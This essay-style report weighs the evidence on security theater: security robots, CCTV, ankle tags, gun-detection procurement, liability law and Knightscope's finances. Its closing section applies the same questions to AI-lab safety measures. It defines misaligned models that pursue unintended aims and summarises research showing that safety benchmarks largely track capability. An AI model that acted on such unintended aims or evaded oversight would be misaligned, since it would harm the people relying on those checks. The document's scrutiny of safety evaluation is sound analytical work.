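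The real evidence about how people feel comes from the 25 human respondents. A persona is a short description given to a model before it answers, so 500 of them give a precise estimate of the model's answers, not of how Koreans feel. When Jang and colleagues swapped the left and right images, Qwen repeated its choice between the delivery robot and the empty street only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Gemma strongly favored the humanoid at night, but the human respondents did not. In both models, older personas liked the delivery robot less, but this pattern is unconfirmed because none of the human respondents was over 60.

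The sample of 25 people is also too small to settle much. The 37% for the humanoid at night comes from 75 comparisons. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval would be about 26% to 48%. But each person judged three streets, so the answers weren't independent, and the true interval is wider and might include an even split.

There is even less research on security robots. For *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (2023), Marcu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 17 Americans in 2020 and showed them pictures of a K5 in places such as an airport, a playground and a residential street. Participants thought its presence alone would deter criminals, and some thought a robot posed less risk of violence against women than a human guard. Reactions again depended on the setting. One woman found the robot more intimidating in a half-empty shopping centre, where it seemed unnecessary, than in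 a busy airport. Another participant welcomed one or two robots but said many would look suspicious.

None of the 17 had knowingly met a security robot, and the Glasgow interviews show how far people can misjudge their own future reactions. When a K5 patrolled LaGuardia Airport in New York, some women reportedly found it creepy. *Survey of Factors for the Prediction of Human Comfort* found that 170 adults in a southeastern US state largely accepted mechanical-looking robots in public, but people can accept a robot without feeling safer. A vendor could get better evidence cheaply by repeating the Home Office's surveys at a site about to get a real robot.

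### The baby with the ankle tag

Reassurance is most valuable when people's fear far exceeds the risk. Schneier defended the radio tags on newborns' ankles on these grounds. At one abduction per 375,000 births, a baby was about 2,600 times as likely to die in infancy as to be abducted. But doctors kept taking his friends' baby away for tests, and a tag could help parents relax while their baby was out of sight.

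If a tag costs \$5 per baby, the hospital would spend about \$1.9 million for each abduction prevented, even if the tags stopped every one. It could probably save more babies by spending the money on medical care. But \$5 is a low price for giving two parents a calmer few days. Schneier made a similar case for tamper-resistant medicine packaging. A poisoner can defeat it with a syringe, but it brought public fear closer to the tiny real risk.

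Fear can also lead people to make worse choices. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, gives the example of people who avoid flying even when it is safer than the alternatives. A checkpoint that stops no hijackers could still do some good if it reassures these people enough to fly.

The tags may do more than comfort parents. Shostack + Friends Blog's *No Child Left Untagged* (2005) quotes a manufacturer's claim that its alarm alerted staff at a Charlotte hospital, who recovered a baby taken from the nursery. If the claim is true, the tag was more than theater there. But the blog remarks that the story reads like a press release, and one case from a seller is weak evidence.

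Schneier assumes that the alarm tags hospitals put on babies calm parents, but he offers no measurements. The studies of cameras and police give some reason to doubt this. A mother who had never thought about abduction might start to when a nurse fastens an alarm to her baby. A hospital could check by asking parents on wards with and without tags how safe they feel.

### When reassurance does harm

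Schneier defended security theater only narrowly. He thought it was usually a bad trade-off, and that politicians and companies mostly use it to avoid the hard work of making people secure. Too much of it also leaves people feeling safer than they are. Glaskowsky reports a related objection from the audience at one of Schneier's talks, that a measure that correctly calms people today will keep them calm if the threat later grows, when they should be worried.

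People who feel safer may also take less care. Ditton asks whether less fearful people might expose themselves to dangers that their fear had helped them avoid. Suppose cameras reduce the risk of each visit to a car park by 12%, the average fall in crime in the large camera review. If drivers respond by visiting 14% more often, about as many become victims as before. That isn't necessarily bad, since the drivers wanted to make those trips and having more people around may deter thieves. It is plainly bad if the camera is a dummy that thieves know is fake, because drivers then visit more often without any protection from it.

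There is little sign that cameras change people's behaviour much on housing estates, where few residents went anywhere new. But in the three town and city centres, between 17% and 62% of people who knew about the cameras agreed that the cameras affected where they walked or drove. Nobody measured whether those people became victims more often.

Even if the only goal is to make people feel safer, money spent on visible security could buy something better. Ditton asked people in Glasgow to compare five cameras with one extra police officer, at about the same cost. Most (77%) thought the cameras would be better at detecting crime, but 68% thought the officer would be better at making people feel safer.

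### The people being watched

Visible surveillance also bothers some people who have done nothing wrong. A third of Ditton's respondents minded cameras watching them in the street, compared with 14% in car parks. Street cameras bothered 38% of people aged 16 to 34, but only 6% of those over 60. Men minded more than women. Of those who minded, 69% thought cameras would erode civil liberties.

Critics have more grounds to object to a robot than to a fixed camera. Marcu and colleagues note that people can sometimes avoid a camera by staying away from the place, but a robot patrols and may follow them. Their participants worried that a robot would misjudge some groups of people, that hackers could take it over, and that nobody could tell who was controlling it. The study may understate these concerns because its sample included no Black participants and, the researchers thought, probably no undocumented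 immigrants.

Defenders reply that most people approve. Just over half of the Glasgow respondents agreed that "only criminals need to fear CCTV", and 70% agreed that cameras might save innocent people from false accusations. In the Home Office study, support stayed above 70% in all but one area after the cameras were installed, and the share of people worried about civil liberties fell slightly from 17%. Marcu's participants would accept surveillance by robots where the risk of crime was high.

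This is good evidence against the claim that the public hates cameras, although approval depends on how researchers ask. In a separate experiment, Ditton found that putting favourable statements about cameras first raised support by as much as 20 percentage points. His main survey had asked about fear of crime first, so he thought 47% might be a more realistic level of acceptance than the 67% he recorded. A majority also can't consent on behalf of the people who bear most of the harm. Taki Allen, who was not a criminal, had good reason to fear the camera that misidentified his bag of Doritos as a gun.

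Marcu's participants thought facial recognition went too far because it could identify people who had committed no crime. An operator can leave it out without losing any visible deterrence, since a robot looks the same either way. But participants assumed that security robots would have it, so leaving it out will reassure people only if the operator tells them it is absent and they believe it.

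## Why organisations buy security they cannot evaluate

Operators often have to take their vendors' word about whether a product would detect a gunman or deter thieves, just as passers-by have to take an operator's word about facial recognition. Many operators buy these products anyway, often for reasons that make sense for them even if the products do little about crime.

### How weak products can drive out good ones

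Protection against rare events is close to a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. A school can run gun-detection software for decades without anyone drawing a gun in front of a camera.

Large organisations with expert staff have the same problem. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014) describes a 2010 review of the US Department of Homeland Security by a National Research Council committee. The committee called the department's methods for natural hazards "near state of the art", with extensive data behind them, but found no adequate risk analysis to guide the department's counterterrorism decisions. Terrorist attacks in the United States are mostly too rare to provide similar data.

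The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 what can happen to a market when sellers know more about quality than buyers. His example was used cars, but the same reasoning applies to gun-detection software. Suppose a school would pay \$1,000 a year for each percentage point of guns that the software catches. Good software catches 90% and costs its vendor \$60,000 a year to provide, while weak software catches 30% and costs \$20,000.

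The school can't tell good software from weak software. If a third of the products on sale are good, the average product is worth \$50,000, and the school won't pay more than that. Good vendors need \$60,000, so they leave the market. Schools eventually realize that only weak software is left, and the price falls to \$30,000 or less. Every school would have been better off buying good software for \$70,000, but no vendor can prove that its software is good.

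Good vendors can survive only if at least half of the products are good. At exactly half, they would break even at a price of \$60,000, while weak vendors would make \$40,000 a year from each school, and that profit would attract more weak vendors.

Someone who buys a bad used car usually finds out within months and can warn others about the dealer. A school with a weak gun detection system may never learn that it is weak, so reputation does less to protect good security vendors.

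Akerlof assumed that sellers know how good their products are. Some security vendors may not, but the result is similar, because a vendor that can't charge more for a product that detects more guns has little reason to pay for tests that count the guns it misses.

Vendors compete on the qualities that buyers notice, such as false alarms. This can worsen the qualities that buyers don't notice. A gun-detection vendor can easily cut false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but the system would then miss more guns, and a school would notice only the drop in false alarms.

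People often deal with risks they don't understand by trusting experts. Schneier's *The Feeling and Reality of Security* gives cancer as an example. An independent laboratory could do this for school security by telling buyers which products work. But a laboratory is useful only if vendors can't influence its reports, which is why the allegation that Evolv helped remove negative findings from a supposedly independent test was so serious.

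### Spending that voters can see

Politicians have another reason to choose visible measures: voters can't reward them for work that nobody sees. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models this with voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. The government can pay for visible measures that each block one kind of attack, such as passenger screening to protect planes, or for hidden measures that work against every kind, such as intelligence work that might uncover any plot.

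A hypothetical example shows why the mix of screening and intelligence matters. Suppose a government has \$100 million to spend on the two. Without protection, a hijacking would succeed 60% of the time and any other attack 40%. Each \$10 million of screening cuts the success rate of hijackings by 10 percentage points, and each \$10 million of intelligence cuts the success rate of every attack by 2 points. Terrorists choose whichever attack is most likely to succeed.

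The government's best choice is to spend \$20 million on screening and \$80 million on intelligence, which leaves every attack with a 24% chance of success. If it spends \$60 million on screening instead, no hijacking can succeed, but terrorists switch to other attacks, which succeed 32% of the time. Voters would be in more danger even though they would see excellent airport security.

Voters can reasonably favour visible security spending if they suspect that politicians would waste or pocket a secret budget, because visible spending is the only kind they can be sure of getting. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that electoral pressure makes governments spend more on visible measures than is best for society. This overspending is worst when the government cares less about terrorism than voters do, when it is keen to divert money to its own ends, and when terrorists have many methods to choose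 from.

Without those conditions, the result weakens or disappears. If terrorists could only hijack planes, the extra screening in the example would make everyone safer. If the government had the same priorities as voters, it would have no reason to neglect the hidden work. And if voters could check that work, perhaps through an auditor they trusted, they could reward it. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that voters demand less from the government on other public services, which would make office more attractive and give politicians a stronger reason to earn re-election through security.

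Shared priorities might not be enough, however. In a related model, *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability*, the government, the voters and a minority community all want to prevent terrorism and have the same information. Electoral pressure can still reduce security, because the government steps up the measures it controls directly and the minority community then cooperates less.

A company's board can put similar pressure on a security manager, but overspending on visible protection may do less harm in a parking lot. The terrorists in the example always switch targets, but when some cars in Mexico got LoJack, only 18% of the prevented thefts moved to other cars. Bueno de Mesquita also judges spending against the mix that would maximise security, so reassurance doesn't count as a benefit.

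### What the law rewards

Businesses may have to defend their security to a jury. In many American states, a victim can sue a property owner over a crime that someone else committed on the property. The victim generally has to show that the owner could have foreseen the crime and failed to take reasonable precautions.

A security measure can be worth buying even if it prevents nothing, because it can help the buyer defend a lawsuit. Suppose a shopping centre has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing a \$10 million lawsuit, and a visible patrol would halve that chance by impressing juries. The patrol would then be worth \$5,000 a year to the centre's owner, whether or not it deters thieves.

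Florida has gone further and put a list of measures into law. Under the Florida Senate's *Multifamily residential property safety and security; presumption against liability* (2023), owners of apartment buildings with at least five units are legally presumed not to be liable for crimes by outsiders if they install deadbolts, window locks, peepholes and lighting to a set standard, train their staff, and get a safety assessment every three years. They also need cameras at the entrances and exits, and must keep the footage for 30 days. The insurer HAI Group quotes a lawyer who expects the presumption to help owners end lawsuits before trial.

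Nobody has to watch the cameras, and schemes that only recorded had no clear effect on crime in the large camera review. The camera requirement may therefore protect owners better than tenants, though footage could help convict someone. The locks and lights are more promising. The Florida Senate bill *An act relating to multifamily residential properties* (2026) proposed denying the presumption to properties with a certain number of reported crimes. That would tie legal protection to results, but it would also give owners a reason to discourage tenants from calling the police.

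Georgia made these lawsuits harder to win in April 2025, after the verdict of nearly \$43 million against an Atlanta pharmacy. According to Security Management's *Georgia Enacts Law Designed to Limit Negligent Security Lawsuits*, most victims must now show that the owner actually knew of similar crimes on the property or within 500 yards. The offender must also have exploited a physical condition of the site that the owner knew about. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Georgia Tort Reform Laws Bring Significant Changes* adds that juries must assign a reasonable share of the fault to the offender, or the judge must order a new trial.

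Two lawyers, both with a financial interest in the question, gave Security Management opposite predictions. Eddie Sorrells, who runs a guard company, thinks clear rules will encourage owners to pay for risk assessments and AI cameras. Michael Haggard, who represents victims, thinks owners will cut security because they have less to fear, and that insurance premiums won't fall.

Haggard's prediction seems more likely, because owners have less reason to buy protection against lawsuits that victims will probably lose. The requirement of actual knowledge could also reward owners for not knowing about crime on their property. A company is harder to sue if it keeps no records than if its software logs every incident in its parking lot, because a victim's lawyer can use the log. Haggard says he turns down cases where the owner has analysed local crime, written a security plan and kept the gates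 working, but the new law gives owners less reason to do any of this.

Insurers see claims from thousands of sites and could in theory correct these incentives by charging less where security works. But a liability insurer pays for lawsuits rather than crimes, so it saves money when a camera helps to defeat a claim, whether or not the camera makes anyone safer.

### When a camera creates liability

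Court decisions suggest that the legal danger of dummy or unwatched cameras comes mainly from what the owner tells people about them.

A landlord in New York normally has to provide only basic protection, such as working locks on the entrance. In *Benitez v Whitehall Apts. Co., LLC* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2008), a 13-year-old girl sued after a man assaulted her in the elevator of her building in 2003. The judge ruled that the landlord had no duty to install cameras, because the locks worked and past crimes nearby didn't make the assault foreseeable.

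But there was a camera in the elevator, and the girl's mother testified that the superintendent had told her somebody was always watching the monitor. The girl said she had never come home alone before the cameras arrived, and wouldn't have done so that day if she had known the camera wasn't working. The judge ruled that a trial had to decide whether the landlord had taken on a duty to watch the cameras and whether the girl had relied on it. She would also have to prove that someone watching could have prevented or interrupted the assault.

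Another tenant made a similar claim in *Zelster v Goldmore Realty Co* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2005). The landlord said the building had one camera, which only recorded, and denied ever promising more. The judge let the case continue so the tenant could try to prove the promise.

Such claims fail without evidence of reliance. New York Appellate Digest (2018) reports a case about an alleyway with a locked gate, lighting and video monitoring. The court rejected this part of the tenant's claim because she hadn't shown that these measures led her to take fewer precautions. In Ohio, the family of a woman who drowned in a condominium pool argued that she had relied on the front desk to watch the pool cameras. The appeal court, quoted in Frank's forum thread *Interesting Customer Fear*, thought it unreasonable to expect a receptionist with many other duties to watch 16 cameras.

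In *Puro v. Neil Enterprises, Inc.* (2009), the Supreme Court of Vermont considered a burglary at an antiques mall that used dummy cameras. Thieves broke in at night and took about \$57,000 of coins and jewelry from two dealers. The dealers said the manager had told one of them that cameras covered every booth at all times, and the other that cameras were everywhere. Some of the cameras were dummies, and only three recorded, and only during business hours. The dealers' contracts blocked their negligence claim, but the court sent their claims of fraud, misrepresentation and consumer fraud back for further proceedings.

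A dummy camera carries less legal risk than a false promise about a real one. A sign that says "monitored 24 hours a day" may frighten thieves, but some tenants will also believe it and take fewer precautions. A lawyer quoted by the Habitat Group knew of an owner who made that promise and paid several hundred thousand dollars to settle with an assault victim. A sign saying that cameras are recording is legally safer if it is true, and may deter some of the same thieves.

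### Grants and laws that favour one vendor

A grant can lead a school to buy a product it wouldn't choose with its own money. Suppose gun detection and better locks each cost \$10,000, and a school values the detection at \$6,000 and the locks at \$9,000, so it buys neither. If the state pays half the cost of gun detection only, the school buys it for \$5,000 and gains \$1,000 in value. If the state instead paid half the cost of whichever one the school chose, the school would buy the locks and gain \$4,000.

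In February 2024 an executive of the gun-detection company ZeroEyes told a Kansas legislative committee that the company could cover 1,300 school buildings for \$8.5 million a year. The presentation included a live demonstration, according to Fortune (2024). Legislators then passed a budget measure with \$5 million in matching funds for districts that hired ZeroEyes rather than a rival. Carpenter (2024) reports that the company hired lobbyists in Kansas and more than a dozen other states that year.

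*Can AI Stop School Shootings?* quotes one school safety director who called the measure "probably the most egregious thing that I have ever read" in legislation. Governor Laura Kelly vetoed the wording in May 2024. Newsday reports that she thought it would turn the programme into a no-bid contract by removing "nearly all potential competition".

In 2025 the Kansas legislature approved \$10 million for gun detection without naming a company, and Governor Kelly signed it. Three companies bid, including ZeroEyes (Carpenter, 2025, *Kansas looking at three bidders for \$10 million contract*). Leaving the choice of company open was fairer to other vendors, but schools still could use the money only for gun detection. State senator Pat Pettey objected that legislators had dropped a popular grant that schools could spend on security more generally. The law required a working system by the end of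 February 2026, but the state still hadn't chosen a vendor in late November 2025, which left little time for testing.

Officials can also favour a vendor by writing a specification that only one company meets. Iowa required schools' gun-detection software to have a federal designation as an anti-terrorism technology, though legislators gave other companies until July 2025 to get one. State representative Ross Wilburn objected that the designation was meant to encourage new technology, not to give one company an advantage. *Can AI Stop School Shootings?* also cites Associated Press reporting that ZeroEyes appeared to be the only qualified vendor under programmes in Michigan and Utah.

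Strict specifications could protect schools, which can't judge gun detection for themselves, by keeping weak products out. Even Techdirt (2024), which criticised these laws, accepted that legislators who want to protect children will want the best product, and that ZeroEyes appeared to be it at the time. But a standard protects buyers only if it measures what they need, such as the share of guns the software catches in a realistic test. If it only describes a product already on the market, it protects the vendor from competition and gives schools no new information.

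Some funding requests still name the vendor. Florida Senate's *ZeroEyes AI Gun Detection Technology Seminole County* (2025), a state senator's request from November, refers to "our best-in-class weapons detection algorithms", which sounds more like the company's marketing than a senator's assessment. An Ohio bill would give schools more choice, with \$25 million in pilot grants that they could spend on either panic alert systems or AI gun detection, according to the legislative attorney Mariah Parr.

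Free or subsidised pilots make a product cheaper to try, but they can mislead buyers who don't decide beforehand what to measure. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports on one of several schools that agreed to help train Wi-AI, a weapons detector from a Carnegie Mellon University spinout. The school turned it off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The pilot exposed a serious fault, but a detector that never raised an alarm because it detected nothing would have caused the school much less trouble.

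### Why it is hard to stop

A manager who removes a security measure takes a personal risk. If someone commits a robbery the following month, people will blame the manager, even if the robbery would have happened anyway. If nothing happens, the employer saves money and hardly anyone notices. The manager may therefore prefer to keep paying for a security robot even if it does nothing to prevent crime.

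A Cato Institute essay on airport screening also suggests a psychological reason, which is that people tend to value things more when they have given up a lot for them. Passengers who have put up with searches for years would find it demeaning to conclude that the searches were pointless, so they come to believe that flying would be dangerous without them. This is plausible, but the essay offers no direct evidence that it happens with airport security.

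Laws can make it even harder to give up security measures that seem useless. A Florida landlord who decides that the entrance cameras are useless and spends the money on guards instead could lose the presumption against liability.

Organisations have dropped many patrol robots, and Chicago dropped ShotSpotter. Most of the robots' recorded problems were easy to see. A product that does its visible job well is likely to stay in use much longer, even if it deters nobody.

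### Contracts that pay for results

A contract can solve much of the lemons problem if the vendor gets paid only when the product passes a test. Suppose a school has police carry unloaded guns past its cameras 30 times, outside school hours and without telling the vendor when. The vendor gets \$80,000 for the year if the software detects the gun at least 24 times, and nothing otherwise.

The good software, which catches 90% of guns, would pass about 97% of the time, and its vendor would make about \$18,000 on average after \$60,000 in costs. The weak software would almost never pass, so its vendor would lose \$20,000 by signing. The school would not have to guess which product is good, because only the good software's vendor would accept the terms. A contract for a robot and its guards could use staged break-ins as the test.

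Deterrence is harder to put in a contract because the number of crimes varies so much by chance. Suppose a robot vendor earns a bonus if crime at a site falls by at least 15% in a year. At a site that averages 40 independent crimes a year, the vendor would earn the bonus about a quarter of the time even if the robot had no effect. If the robot prevented 15% of crimes, the vendor would still miss the bonus about half the time.

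If the contract instead covered 20 such sites together and required a fall of 8%, the vendor would earn the bonus about 5% of the time with the useless robot and about 94% of the time with the effective one. The buyer would still need comparison sites without robots, or the vendor would earn the bonus whenever crime fell across the city. Comparison sites add some random variation, so the buyer would need more sites in total.

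Few buyers have that many sites, but a state does. Kansas could have drawn lots to decide which of its 1,300 school buildings got gun detection first, then published the false alarms, response times and results of staged tests. Even that many schools would have too few shootings to show whether the software prevented any. The published results could help every district, but no district has much reason to pay for such a test alone.

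The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) argues that states can already use their purchasing rules to deal with poorly tested school technology. There is little evidence yet on how well such rules work for security products. The most encouraging case is the San Antonio airport, which tested a K5 on a specific job for one month and so had grounds to turn down the lease.

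New York chose the wrong measure for its ShotSpotter contract, a score that ignored false alarms. Counting only the alerts that police confirmed would have created the opposite problem, because the company would have received no credit for detecting real gunfire that left no evidence. The city could have avoided both problems by firing blanks at times and places the company didn't know about and counting how many the company reported.

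## What robots, guards and cameras cost per crime prevented

To decide whether a robot is worth buying, a buyer has to weigh its price against the crime it prevents. Robots cost less per hour than guards, but the two don't do the same work, so cost per crime prevented is a more useful comparison than hourly rate.

### The price of an hour

The San Antonio airport would have paid \$21,000 to lease its K5 robot for a year, according to 404 Media. That is about \$2.40 for every hour of the year. Private guards in the United States earn an average of about \$40,000 a year, or \$19 an hour. Keeping one guard on site around the clock takes 4.2 full-time staff (168 hours a week divided by 40), so wages come to about \$168,000 a year.

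Clients pay more than the guards' wages because a guard firm also has to cover payroll taxes, insurance and managers. Knightscope's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, provides some evidence on the mark-up. In the first month or so after Knightscope bought the guard firm Event Risk, the guards brought in \$2.35 million and cost \$1.94 million to provide. Clients therefore paid about \$1.21 for each dollar of direct cost. At that rate, the round-the-clock guards would cost at least \$204,000 a year.

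The robot's price doesn't include the wages of the people who respond to its alerts and, sometimes, of those who look after it. During the Times Square pilot, two police officers accompanied the K5 for six hours a night. Police officers earn about twice as much as guards, so a year of that escort would have cost about \$168,000 in wages, as much as the round-the-clock guards.

One lease is weak evidence of a market price, so the calculations below also include a robot that costs \$70,000 a year, or \$8 an hour.

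### The break-even effect

Let $A$ be the annual cost of a security measure, $N$ the number of incidents a year without it, and $c$ the cost of each incident. The measure pays for itself only if the share of incidents it prevents is at least

$$e^* = \frac{A}{N\,c}.$$

A parking lot with 40 incidents a year at \$2,000 each loses \$80,000 a year. The \$21,000 robot would have to prevent 26% of those incidents to break even. The guards would have to prevent 210%, so they couldn't break even through prevention alone. The table shows how the break-even share changes with the site.

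| Incidents a year | Cost of each | Robot at \$21,000 | Robot at \$70,000 | Guards at \$168,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | \$2,000 | 105% | 350% | 840% |
| 40 | \$2,000 | 26% | 88% | 210% |
| 100 | \$2,000 | 11% | 35% | 84% |
| 40 | \$10,000 | 5% | 18% | 42% |

Nobody has measured what share of incidents a robot prevents. If it matched the average camera scheme, which reduced crime by 12%, it would prevent about five of the 40 incidents at a cost of \$4,375 each, more than twice what an incident costs. The lot would need 88 incidents a year for the robot to break even, or 525 if the robot only matched the 2% reduction from cameras that nobody watches. The robot would cover its cost if it matched the 37% reduction for cameras in car parks, but that estimate is very uncertain.

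By the same reasoning, a 12% reduction in the lot with 40 incidents is worth \$9,600 a year, so the cameras have to cost less than that to install, run and repair. Cameras that someone watches live reduced crime by 15% and would be worth \$12,000 a year, while cameras that only record would be worth \$1,600.

Live monitoring would therefore add at most \$10,400 a year, enough to pay for about ten hours of a person's time a week. Round-the-clock monitoring would have to cover at least 17 such lots to be worth the wages. This helps explain why vendors want one analyst to watch so many cameras.

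### Whose losses count

The \$2,000 per incident is an assumption, and the right figure depends on whose losses you count. When a thief breaks a car window to take a bag, the driver usually loses much more than the owner of the lot. If each break-in costs the owner only \$300 in staff time and lost customers, the robot would have to prevent 175% of them to break even. An owner who considers only profit would turn it down, even at a site where it would save drivers more than it cost.

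Owners may also count benefits other than crime prevention. If the robot is worth \$5,000 a year in defending lawsuits, as in the earlier example of a shopping centre, the break-even share falls from 26% to 20%. For society as a whole, the share rises, because a theft that moves to another street still has a victim. If 18% of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere, as happened with LoJack in Mexico, the robot would have to cut incidents on the site by 32% to break even.

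Rare but serious crimes can account for most of the expected loss. If the lot also had one serious assault every five years, at a cost of \$500,000, the expected loss would rise from \$80,000 to \$180,000 a year and the robot's break-even share would drop to 12%. But that assumes the robot prevents assaults at the same rate as thefts, and cameras have shown no clear effect on violence. If it prevents only thefts, it still has to stop 26% of them to break even. Sellers who include the cost of an assault in their calculations should therefore have evidence that their product prevents assaults.

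### Supervision, repairs and other duties

A robot needs some human help. If a guard spends an hour a day checking its alerts and freeing it when it gets stuck, that adds about \$7,000 a year. If the robot is also out of order one day in ten, it can act on only 36 of the 40 incidents. It then has to prevent 39% of the incidents that happen while it is working:

$$\frac{21{,}000 + 7{,}000}{0.9 \times 80{,}000} \approx 0.39.$$

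Guards cost much less per crime prevented once their other duties are counted. They let visitors in, give first aid and walk nervous employees to their cars. If a site values that work at \$147,000 a year, only the remaining \$21,000 of their wages counts as spending on crime prevention, the same as the robot's lease.

A robot can also pay for itself without preventing any crime, by replacing guards. If a guard costs \$40,000 a year for a 40-hour week, the robot's lease costs as much as 21 hours of guarding a week, and cutting more hours than that saves money. This saving is easier to justify to a finance director than deterrence because it shows up on the payroll. It is a false economy if crime rises without the guards, or if the site has to hire someone else to open the doors.

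A site can also hire guards for only part of the day. If 30 of the 40 incidents happen during the same four hours each night, a guard for those hours costs \$28,000 a year and has to prevent 47% of the incidents in that period to break even. Two guards visiting for a total of four hours a week, as police did on London Underground platforms, would cost about \$8,000 a year in wages, plus travel between sites, and would break even by preventing 10% of incidents.

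The London patrols achieved about that reduction, though guards might achieve less because they can't make arrests. Short, unpredictable visits still cost less than half as much as the robot and are better supported by evidence, so a buyer with a modest budget should probably try them first.

### Can Knightscope keep its prices this low?

The price of a robot also depends on its supplier's finances. Knightscope (2026) reported revenue of \$11.3 million for 2025, a gross loss of \$4.8 million and a net loss of \$33.8 million. For each dollar of revenue, it spent about \$1.42 on providing its products and services, before research, sales and administration, so shareholders were on average subsidising customers.

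Knightscope completed its purchase of Event Risk on 27 February 2026 for about \$18.0 million in cash, shares and later payments, more than it earned in all of 2025. In its announcement, Knightscope (2026) explained that many large buyers require a licensed guard firm that can respond to incidents, and often disqualify companies that sell only technology before evaluating them. This suggests that many buyers want to know who will respond to an incident. Because the reason is commercial, the purchase doesn't show that the robots had failed to deter crime.

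The table shows the results since then. The second-quarter figures are from Quartr's *Knightscope (KSCP) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and the others are from the company.

| Period | Revenue | Gross margin | Net loss | Cash at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | \$11.3 million | −\$4.8 million | \$33.8 million | \$20.6 million |
| January to March 2026 | \$6.0 million | \$0.5 million | \$10.3 million | \$11.4 million |
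| April to June 2026 | \$9.0 million | \$0.7 million | \$14.1 million | \$8.2 million |
| July to September 2026 | \$8.7 million | \$0.4 million | \$11.8 million | \$6.8 million |

### How much of the growth came from guards

Knightscope announced that its third-quarter revenue was 177% higher than a year earlier. Human guards probably account for all of that growth. Knightscope's *Form 10-Q* (2025) reported \$1.9 million in revenue from services and \$1.2 million from products, such as emergency phones, for the third quarter of 2025, before the company had any guards to hire out. A year later, revenue was \$8.6 million from services and \$0.1 million from products.

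If revenue from robots, monitoring and maintenance stayed at \$1.9 million, the guards brought in about \$6.7 million, or 77% of all revenue. That is more than the total increase of \$5.5 million because product sales fell. The guards would account for less than the whole increase only if revenue from the other services had grown by more than 58% in a year. In the first quarter, service revenue excluding the guards fell by 14%, from \$2.11 million to \$1.82 million.

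Counting the two companies as one throughout gives a fairer measure of growth. On that basis, first-quarter revenue rose by 39% rather than the reported 106%, according to Knightscope's *CEO Letter · Q1 2026* (2026). The combined companies took in \$9.96 million that quarter, more than Knightscope reported for either of the next two. The combined business therefore shrank between the first and third quarters, even as the company reported triple-digit growth. The drop came from product sales, which can vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Services, including guards, grew by about 5%.

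Guards also provided \$411,000 of the company's \$465,000 gross margin in the first quarter, although they had been part of the company for only about a month. The other services still lost money, costing about \$1.26 for each dollar they earned. If the San Antonio lease had the same ratio of costs to revenue, Knightscope would have had to charge about \$26,500 just to cover its direct costs, and the break-even share in the example would rise from 26% to 33%. This estimate is rough because those services include maintaining emergency phones as well as leasing robots.

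### Debt, losses and the December cuts

Knightscope had about \$4.6 million of debt at the end of March 2026, not the \$273 million that 404 Media reported. Its total liabilities were \$25.6 million. Its accumulated deficit, the sum of its losses since it was founded, was \$237.3 million. Investors covered most of those losses with money the company doesn't have to pay back. The reported figure may be the deficit with two digits swapped. Adding the losses of the next two quarters brings the deficit to about \$263 million by the end of September.

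Knightscope's lack of cash is more pressing than its debt. On 2 December, Knightscope (2026) announced that it would cut its cash operating costs by about \$24 million a year and aimed to use less than \$5 million a quarter. At that rate, the \$6.8 million it had at the end of September would last about four months. The company has stayed in business by selling new shares, which raised \$9.0 million in the first quarter. Its filing for that quarter acknowledged substantial doubt about whether it could continue for another year without raising more money.

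Guarding alone is unlikely to close the gap. At guarding's gross margin of about 17%, Knightscope would need roughly \$69 million of guard revenue a quarter to cover its third-quarter operating expenses of \$12.0 million. Even if the cuts removed \$6 million of those expenses, it would need about \$34 million, nearly four times its total revenue.

A customer who leases a robot depends on the supplier for software, monitoring and repairs, so a cost comparison should account for the supplier's finances. A customer who dismisses guards to pay for a robot could end up with neither if the supplier fails. A short lease limits that risk, but it also lets the supplier raise the price sooner.

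Knightscope spent \$4.7 million on research and development in the first quarter, more than the \$3.7 million it earned from everything except guards. Some of the spending went toward its next robot, the K7, which it has since begun to manufacture. The company reports about \$27 million in renewals and new business since May 2026 but doesn't separate robots from guards.

Other robot makers are looking for different work. Daxbot now sends its robots to check whether sidewalks meet accessibility standards, and 404 Media counted at least nine cities that had hired it for this. A city can test the service by measuring a few of the same sidewalks itself, which is far easier than finding out how many thieves a robot has scared away.

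## Safety measures at AI laboratories: protection or appearance

The safety of the most capable AI models is far harder to check than a sidewalk survey. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their models for dangerous behaviour, monitor them in use, and sometimes delay work until their safeguards improve. The worst harms they want to prevent have never happened, and the companies hold most of the evidence about their safety measures. Outsiders are in much the same position as a school that buys gun-detection software and can't tell whether it works.

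AI laboratories have to guard against people who misuse a model, for example to break into computers, and against the model itself. A model may be misaligned, meaning that it acts on aims its developers didn't intend. A safety measure can work even if it is hard to check, though some critics call these measures theater. The questions a buyer should ask about a patrol robot also apply to each measure: what it detects, who responds, whom it reassures, and what result would show that it had failed.

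### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) checks whether safety benchmarks measure safety or just general ability.

They collected the scores of dozens of models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. From these they calculated one capability score per model, using the weighted average that best captures how the models differ. (It captured about three quarters of the variation.) They then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by capability. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is

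$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If the rankings are identical, $\rho$ is 1, and if one reverses the other, it is −1. With five models and only the top two swapped, it is 0.9.

Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with model capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. On a few benchmarks, more capable models scored worse. For example, they did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

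Suppose a company's old model scored 55 on a truthfulness benchmark and its new one scores 70. If other models of the same general ability average 68, the company can credit its safety work with only about two of the 15 points gained. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when a company presents the whole gain as progress on safety.

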